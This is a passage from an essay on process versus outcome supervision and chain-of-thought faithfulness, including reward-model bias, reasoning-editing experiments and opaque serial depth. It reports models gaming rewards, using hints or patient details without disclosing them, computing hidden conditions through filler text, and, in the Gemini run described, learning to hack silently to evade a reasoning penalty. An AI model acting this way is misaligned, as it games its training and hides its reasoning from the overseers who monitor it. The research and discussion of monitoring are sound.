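In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found a second weakness, a bias toward approving steps. On a benchmark of individual steps, a leading scorer approved 69.3% of the incorrect steps and rejected only about 4% of the correct ones. They attribute this partly to training data that contains mostly correct steps, which teaches a scorer to approve. In the labels that Lightman and colleagues released, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because one mistake makes a solution incorrect while its other steps still count as correct.

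Approving a bad step does more damage than rejecting a good one. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of a model's solutions are correct, and that a checker accepts all of these but also accepts a fraction $\alpha$ of the wrong ones. If the model writes more and more solutions and picks one that the checker accepts, the chance that it is correct approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 71%, no matter how many solutions the model writes. If the checker rejected some correct solutions but accepted no wrong ones, the limit would be 100%, though the model would need more attempts.

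If $p$ falls to 0.02 on harder problems and the checker stays as good as before, the formula's limit drops to 17%. A scorer can therefore fail under a shift without getting worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, because wrong solutions now greatly outnumber right ones. In practice, it may also get worse.

Agrawal and colleagues trained the scorer to rank a correct step above an incorrect one that follows the same beginning. This reduced the share of incorrect steps it approved, though only to 47.1%, and raised the share of correct steps it rejected to 12.7%. The improved scorer chose better solutions, with especially large gains on solutions from a different family of models. Using it to train a small model raised accuracy on school word problems from 31% to 43%, but slightly lowered accuracy on two harder sets.

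Training with a scorer that judges each step fairly well might still not produce a sound method. In the small model studied in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, rewarding steps alone led to solutions whose parts looked plausible but contradicted one another, while rewarding answers alone led to more slips in arithmetic and derivation. Combining the two rewards produced fewer serious errors than using either alone.

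### Whether step labels are needed at all

If scoring steps is this error-prone, developers might prefer to score results and rely on training to identify which steps were responsible. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this need not take vastly more data than scoring steps.

In their setting, each step has a true reward and the learner sees only the total for each attempt. Suppose that a solution has two steps. Starting with $a$ and finishing with $c$ earns 1.0, $a$ then $d$ earns 0.6, and $b$ then $c$ earns 0.7. The learner can work out that $b$ then $d$ would earn $0.6 + 0.7 - 1.0 = 0.3$, although it has never seen that combination. With many attempts, it can fit rewards for individual steps by ordinary regression. If $J(\pi)$ is the true average reward of a new policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ is the estimate from the fitted rewards, then with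 probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$\left|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration. The coverage measure $C$ is the largest ratio, over all situations and steps, of how often the new policy takes a step in a situation to how often the training data contain it. The bound requires the data to cover single steps rather than whole solutions, which is much easier.

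The theorem removes one reason for step labels, but it doesn't affect the argument about distribution shift. If the new policy takes a step that the data never contain, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The setting also assumes that an outcome is the sum of the true rewards of its steps. That assumption fails in the example of the man with the face masks, whose answer was right although one step was nonsense. If people want to reward sound steps and the outcome fully rewards an unsound one, more outcome labels won't correct the mistake.

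Still, a model can learn a lot about steps from outcomes. Uesato and colleagues found that a checker trained only on final answers agreed better with people's step labels than with the answer labels used to train it. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) turned this into a method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their checker reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step and then labels the final answer right or wrong. Its reward depends only on the label it gives the final answer.

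On a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, this training raised one small model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. The training used only 3,200 solutions, with no step labels. A checker trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues scored 56.5, but that comparison is unfair to the human labels because the checker used an older model. The small model's improvement over its own starting score is better evidence of the training's effect.

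Fan and colleagues also explain when the method should work. Let $Z$ be the checker's written reasoning, $Y$ the true labels of the steps, $D$ the true outcome, and $R$ what the checker has registered about the solution before it starts to reason. They prove that

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\geq\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is how much information the reasoning contains about the steps. The right side combines the checker's initial uncertainty about the outcome, a term that grows with its error rate $P_e$ (up to 50%), and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if someone knew which steps were right. If the outcome starts as a coin flip, the error rate is 5% and the steps fully determine the outcome, the reasoning contains at least 0.71 bits about the steps. This small amount could consist of knowing that some step is wrong without knowing which one,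 so the proof doesn't explain why the checker located errors so well.

The conditions matter for the wider argument. If a shortcut reveals the outcome in advance, the first term is small and the checker doesn't need to examine the steps. The last term is large if sound steps often lead to bad outcomes, as in medicine. On tasks where an AI agent searches for information or uses software tools, the gains averaged only 2.5 to 5.4 points, from starting scores in the low forties.

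### Counterfactual tests as rewards

In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to reward causal invariance directly. They describe a model's answer as depending on causal factors, such as the rules of arithmetic, and on spurious cues, such as the word "average" triggering a fixed formula. They found that the scores from two existing step scorers tracked the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the reasoning.

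Their method divides a solution into steps and takes $u$, the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at the end of a step. It adds small random changes to produce altered states $\tilde u$, and compares the model's probabilities for each possible answer before and after, written $q$ and $\tilde q$. The reward for the step is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert q - \tilde q\rVert^2}{\tau}\right)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert \tilde u\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}\right],$$

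where $\tau$, $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. The first term is high if the answer hardly changes. The second is meant to stop the model from earning reward with empty steps that are stable only because they contain nothing.

Training combined this reward with the usual one for correct answers. Across six sets of mathematical problems, it raised the average accuracy of three models by 3.1 to 4.6 points, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 for ordinary outcome-based training. It beat the best competing method by 0.9 to 2.2 points.

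Causal invariance probably doesn't explain these gains. Adding random noise to a model's internal state doesn't intervene on the problem. A model that confidently applies the wrong formula will also give the same answer after a small disturbance, so the first term rewards confidence as well as sound reasoning. The supporting theorem assumes that the disturbances cover directions that don't affect the answer, but the noise goes in every direction, including those that do.

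The second term has a problem too, because it can't be used to tell full steps from empty ones. If the noise is a fixed proportion $\alpha$ of the size of $u$, as the method specifies, then the average of $\lVert \tilde u\rVert^2$ is $(1 + \alpha^2)\lVert u\rVert^2$, so the term is close to $1 + \alpha^2$ for every step. Wang, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that each part of the reward helps. A more direct test of invariance would change the problem itself, for example by rewording it or altering an irrelevant detail, and check whether the reasoning changes only where it should.

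### Open problems and exact checking

By late 2026, AI systems were solving mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. Open problems are unfamiliar in the sense that no training data contain their solutions, so these results are strong evidence against the idea that AI systems can only repeat methods they have seen work. They are weaker evidence about which kind of training is responsible. Outcome rewards are common in training for mathematics and probably contributed. But models trained on mathematical writing have also learned from a vast number of proofs that people wrote and other people checked, and success on open problems can't separate these influences.

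Proof also blurs the distinction between the two kinds of supervision. When a program checks a formal proof with steps $z_1, \dots, z_T$, the reward for the result is

$$R_{\text{out}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{z_t \text{ follows from the steps before it}\},$$

provided that the last step is the statement to prove. A proof passes only if every step is sound, so a system can't earn the reward with the kind of nonsense that Uesato and colleagues found. Rewarding the result and requiring valid steps come to the same thing here. The rules of inference don't change from one problem to the next, either, whereas a symptom's relation to an illness can change from one hospital to the next.

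Exact checking also makes unreliable systems useful. If one attempt in a thousand is a correct proof, a system needs about a thousand attempts on average to find one, and the checker rejects the rest. If the checker instead wrongly accepted 1% of failures, then by the formula for imperfect checkers, only about 9% of the accepted attempts would be correct. A mathematician with an exact checker can trust a proof without knowing how the system found it. Doctors have no such checker for a treatment plan, so they need some other reason to trust the method that produced it.

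## Whether the written steps produce the answer

The reasoning written above a model's treatment plan justifies a doctor's trust in the plan only if the model used that reasoning to reach it.

### Byrnes's objection and a reply

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that scoring steps amounts to supervising a process. He imagines asking an AI system to design cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to detect obstacles. The system thinks, prints a first step such as a list of existing technical approaches, then thinks again and prints a second step. Each printed step is the result of computation that nobody sees, so scoring the steps means scoring many small outcomes, and a model could learn an unstable shortcut for producing any one of them. Scoring the steps doesn't ensure that the printed process is the only one going on.

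A chain of thought is the steps that a language model writes before its answer. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that researchers studying current language models should by default examine how the model's hidden states change, instead of assuming that the written chain is the reasoning.

Byrnes accepts that scoring each action before its consequences play out removes the reward for actions like nudging users' preferences, however much hidden thinking went into them. But the argument about extrapolation also requires that the written steps produce the answer. If the model used another method, people's approval of the written one is no reason to expect good answers in new conditions.

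Stuhlmüller and Byun's essay predates this objection but suggests a reply. Ought concedes that neural networks are always partly outcome-based, because training adjusts every layer to whatever makes the whole network succeed. It proposes breaking a long task into small pieces that each make sense on their own, and limiting both the hidden computation in each piece and the unreadable information that passes between pieces. In a review of research on iron supplements, one piece might be deciding whether a particular study was a randomized trial. A model that sees only the study and that question has little room to pursue a different plan, and a person can check its answer.

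Dividing a task into small steps doesn't rule out shortcuts. A model might call a study randomized whenever its summary contains the word "placebo", and usually be right. A reviewer could find that shortcut with a few well-chosen studies, but a shortcut inside a single judgment about iron supplements would be much harder to find. Each step must also keep doing what its name describes, and Ought warns that training the whole chain on its final results soon changes what the steps do.

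### Editing the reasoning

Whether a model uses its written steps to produce its answer is a causal question. Hidden computation could produce both the steps and the answer, much as air pressure affects both a barometer and the weather. To test this, researchers change a step and check whether the answer changes.

Let $g$ be the endorsed method, $x$ the question and $z_1, z_2, \dots$ the written steps. If someone replaces step $z_t$ with $z'_t$, a model that carries out the method should give the answer

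$$y\left(do(z_t = z'_t)\right) = g(x, z_{1:t-1}, z'_t).$$

If the written steps produce the answer, editing a step should change the answer to whatever the new step implies, and the answer should stay the same if the edit makes no difference to the method.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran early tests of this kind on a 175-billion-parameter model. They cut the model's written reasoning short, inserted a mistake into it, had a model reword it, or replaced it with rows of dots. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two numbers and chose 7.2%. When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

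The edit clearly affected the answer, so the answer depended at least partly on the written text. But 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is, and nothing in the written steps explains the final choice. The test counts any change of answer as reliance on the reasoning, a weaker condition than the one in the equation.

To summarize the results, Lanham and colleagues measured how often the answer stayed the same when they made the edit at different points. If $s(u)$ is that share for an edit a fraction $u$ of the way through the reasoning, the score is roughly

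$$\int_0^1 \left(1 - s(u)\right)\,du,$$

so 0 means that the answer never changed. These are the scores for four of the eight sets of questions:

| Questions | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
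| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the science questions, the model could nearly always have given the same answer without writing any reasoning, so the reasoning had little effect on its answers. On the logic questions, the reasoning changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its written steps even when they are of little use.

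An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. A person who loses a page of notes can redo the calculation and get the same answer, even though they used the notes the first time. Lanham and colleagues let the model keep writing after an inserted mistake, so it could correct the mistake. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) prevents this by corrupting a step and deleting everything after it. It then looks for the position in the chain where a corrupted step matters most.

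The other two edits tested whether the model was using the text in hidden ways. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, so the model probably wasn't storing information in its choice of words. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no benefit over answering immediately, which suggested the model wasn't using the extra room for unwritten computation.

The result with dots no longer holds for the best models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 frontier models on three artificial reasoning tasks and found that meaningless filler text improved many of them, by up to 13 percentage points. Filler also let Claude Opus 4.5 satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on its main task, and a reviewer could not have learned about the arithmetic from reading the text.

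*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) gives some direct support for Ought's approach of splitting tasks into small pieces. It reports that when a model split a question into subquestions, corrupting the reasoning changed its final answer much more often than with an ordinary chain of thought. The benefit was less consistent when the researchers cut the reasoning short. With at least one form of decomposition, the model still needed relatively little of the text to reach the same answer.

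### What the text leaves out

Another kind of experiment changes the question instead of the reasoning. Researchers add a hint, such as a remark that the answer is probably A, and look for cases where the model switches to A. They then check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it.

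*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model. The model's thinking text referred to the hint in about 88% of cases, but its answer to the user did so in only 33%. In 12% of cases, neither did. So a reviewer learns much more from the thinking text than from the explanation in the answer.

The 88% is probably too high, because the test looked for keywords. A model that writes "the hint suggests A, but I should work it out myself" and then chooses A has mentioned the hint but misdescribed its effect.

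*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) shows a similar gap between using a step and disclosing it. Researchers inserted a sentence into a model's thinking, for instance that it should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The inserted step was a cause of the models' answers, but their own accounts of those answers were unreliable because they didn't disclose its influence.

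It would be convenient if these omissions happened only on easy questions, where the model already knows its answer and writes a justification afterwards. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that they also happen on hard ones. In one of their tasks, a small model chose among ten thyroid diagnoses using a patient's laboratory values and other details. They compared how often it gave the right diagnosis with a detail in the record, $p_1$, and with that detail deleted, $p_0$. The share of right answers that depended on the detail is then at least

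$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

If the model is right 50% of the time when the record includes the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't, then sex influenced at least a fifth of the right answers the model gave when it was included.

Bürger and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning, so it can't have picked the diagnosis first and justified it later. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a factor in its written reasoning.

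They also tested how these details affected the answer. They took reasoning that the model had written when the record lacked the detail, kept it fixed, added the detail to the record and asked for a diagnosis. Adding the patient's sex in this way produced only about 7% of its full effect, and adding the thyroxine entry about 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have come from changes in what the model wrote. Including the patient's sex in the record changed the model's written reasoning about the laboratory values, even though that reasoning never mentioned sex.

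This is a serious problem for the fourth premise. The written steps did help to produce these answers, and editing them would probably have shown that the model relied on them, but a reviewer could not have learned from the text that the diagnosis also depended on sex. Sex may be a good clue to thyroid disease, but if its relation to the diagnosis were different at another clinic, someone who had approved the reasoning would have no warning.

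The models in these experiments had at most 31 billion parameters, and none of the tasks gave a model a reason to hide anything. The method can identify what share of the answers depended on a detail, but not which ones.

### A penalty that taught silence

Training can also widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and the method it actually uses. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it as intended) to the model's written reasoning.

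Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. But features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 silent and 89 openly discussed. If shortcuts increased in line with the features that indicate them, there would be 126 at the end, 46 silent and 80 openly discussed. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen by only about a tenth. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought it had largely stopped cheating.

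The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the absence of such mentions in the first run. The penalty did not necessarily cause the rise in hacking, since ordinary training on results can also teach shortcuts.

A model that is penalized for showing a shortcut in its written reasoning can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the text. Leaving it out often scores higher, because the shortcut still earns reward. The same applies when training rewards reasoning that reviewers endorse. If a diagnosis that relies on the patient's sex is more often right, and reviewers mark down any mention of sex, training favors relying on the patient's sex without mentioning it.

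Scoring steps is safer where the written steps have to be complete for the conclusion to follow, which is true of arithmetic but seldom of medical judgment. A reviewer of a mathematical solution checks whether each line follows from the ones before it. The reviewer can therefore see the gap left by deleting an invalid line, whereas deleting the admission of a shortcut leaves no gap.

OpenAI had studied deliberate pressure of this kind in its 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*. The paper found that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking far better by reading a stronger model's reasoning than by watching only that model's actions and outputs. Adding such a monitor to the training reward improved agents when the pressure was weak. But a model can learn to evade a monitor that is part of its reward, and Google now cites its accident as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning.

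### Tasks too long for hidden computation

A model is less able to reason without writing when a task requires more consecutive steps than it can perform internally. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this precise. A transformer writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it back.

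Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that a model can perform between readable outputs. For a transformer with $L$ layers, $T$ tokens of text and $D$ numbers in each internal state, it grows in proportion to at most

$$L(\log T + \log D).$$

For the largest Gemma 3 model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound of $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ elementary operations. Doubling the amount of text, $T$, adds only 20, so a longer prompt barely increases the room for a hidden chain. The bound counts individual additions and multiplications, most of which go into routine work inside the layers, so it doesn't show how many steps of ordinary reasoning would fit.

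Suppose a task needs $n$ operations, each using the result of the one before, and the model can do at most $d$ of them per token. The model then has to write down at least $\lceil n/d \rceil - 1$ intermediate results. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $d = 50$, that is 19.

Whether a task is too long for hidden computation depends on the shortest possible method, not the endorsed one. A person adding 1,024 numbers one at a time performs 1,023 additions in a row. A network that adds them in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, needs only ten rounds. A task can therefore look too long for hidden computation because people know only the slow method. In that case, a model might use a different method from the one it writes.

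The evidence broadly supports the idea that models rely on their written steps when they need them to reach the answer. Lanham and colleagues gave models addition problems of varying length and found that the written work changed the answer more often on harder problems and in smaller models. On seven of their eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion, presumably because the larger model could do more of the work without writing. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues tested whether models could hide reasoning that a task required them to write out. According to Bürger and colleagues, monitors detected that reasoning perfectly or almost perfectly.

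The thyroid results show why a long task doesn't guarantee that the written steps record every factor behind the answer. The model needed to write to reach a diagnosis, but it didn't need to write about the patient's sex, which could slightly influence many other steps. Bürger and colleagues hypothesize that text reliably records a factor only when dealing with that factor alone takes many consecutive steps. Even then, the model could in principle write something unrelated while it worked.

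The limit on hidden computation also depends on how developers build models. DiffusionGemma revises its text over many rounds instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can read the states between rounds, but 28.6 times if they can't.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that hidden depth in open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years, mostly with the number of layers. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of its current frontier models within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Designs that feed hidden states back into the model could increase depth sharply. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report this depth, which developers can calculate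 before training. The measure can't replace tests of the text, though, because it excludes the effects of reinforcement learning by design. During Google's run, the measured depth would have stayed the same while the share of silent hacks tripled.

### When approving the text means approving the method

Written steps most clearly produce the answer when they are a program. Lanham and colleagues mention systems in which a language model writes a program and an interpreter runs it to get the answer. The program produces the answer by construction, as the equations do in a physics-based weather model. Hidden computation still determined which program the model wrote, but once people have examined the program and decided to keep it, its origin no longer affects what it will do with new inputs. If the model writes a new program for every question, however, the hidden computation behind each program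 matters again.

When the steps are written in ordinary prose, a reviewer needs evidence from experiments. Editing a step should change the answer in the way the edited step implies. Changing a detail of the question that the reasoning never uses should not change the answer, and the thyroid model failed this test. The reviewer also needs to know whether training rewarded the model for how its reasoning looked, because such training can remove the sentences that would have revealed another method.

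To support a claim about extrapolation, researchers would also have to run these tests under the new conditions. A model might follow its written steps only on problems it can't solve with a shortcut, and a distribution shift can change which problems those are. Models seem to rely more on the written steps when problems are harder, which is mildly encouraging because unfamiliar problems are often harder. But the thyroid cases were hard too, and a doctor could have approved every sentence of the model's reasoning without approving its use of the patient's sex, which the reasoning didn't mention.
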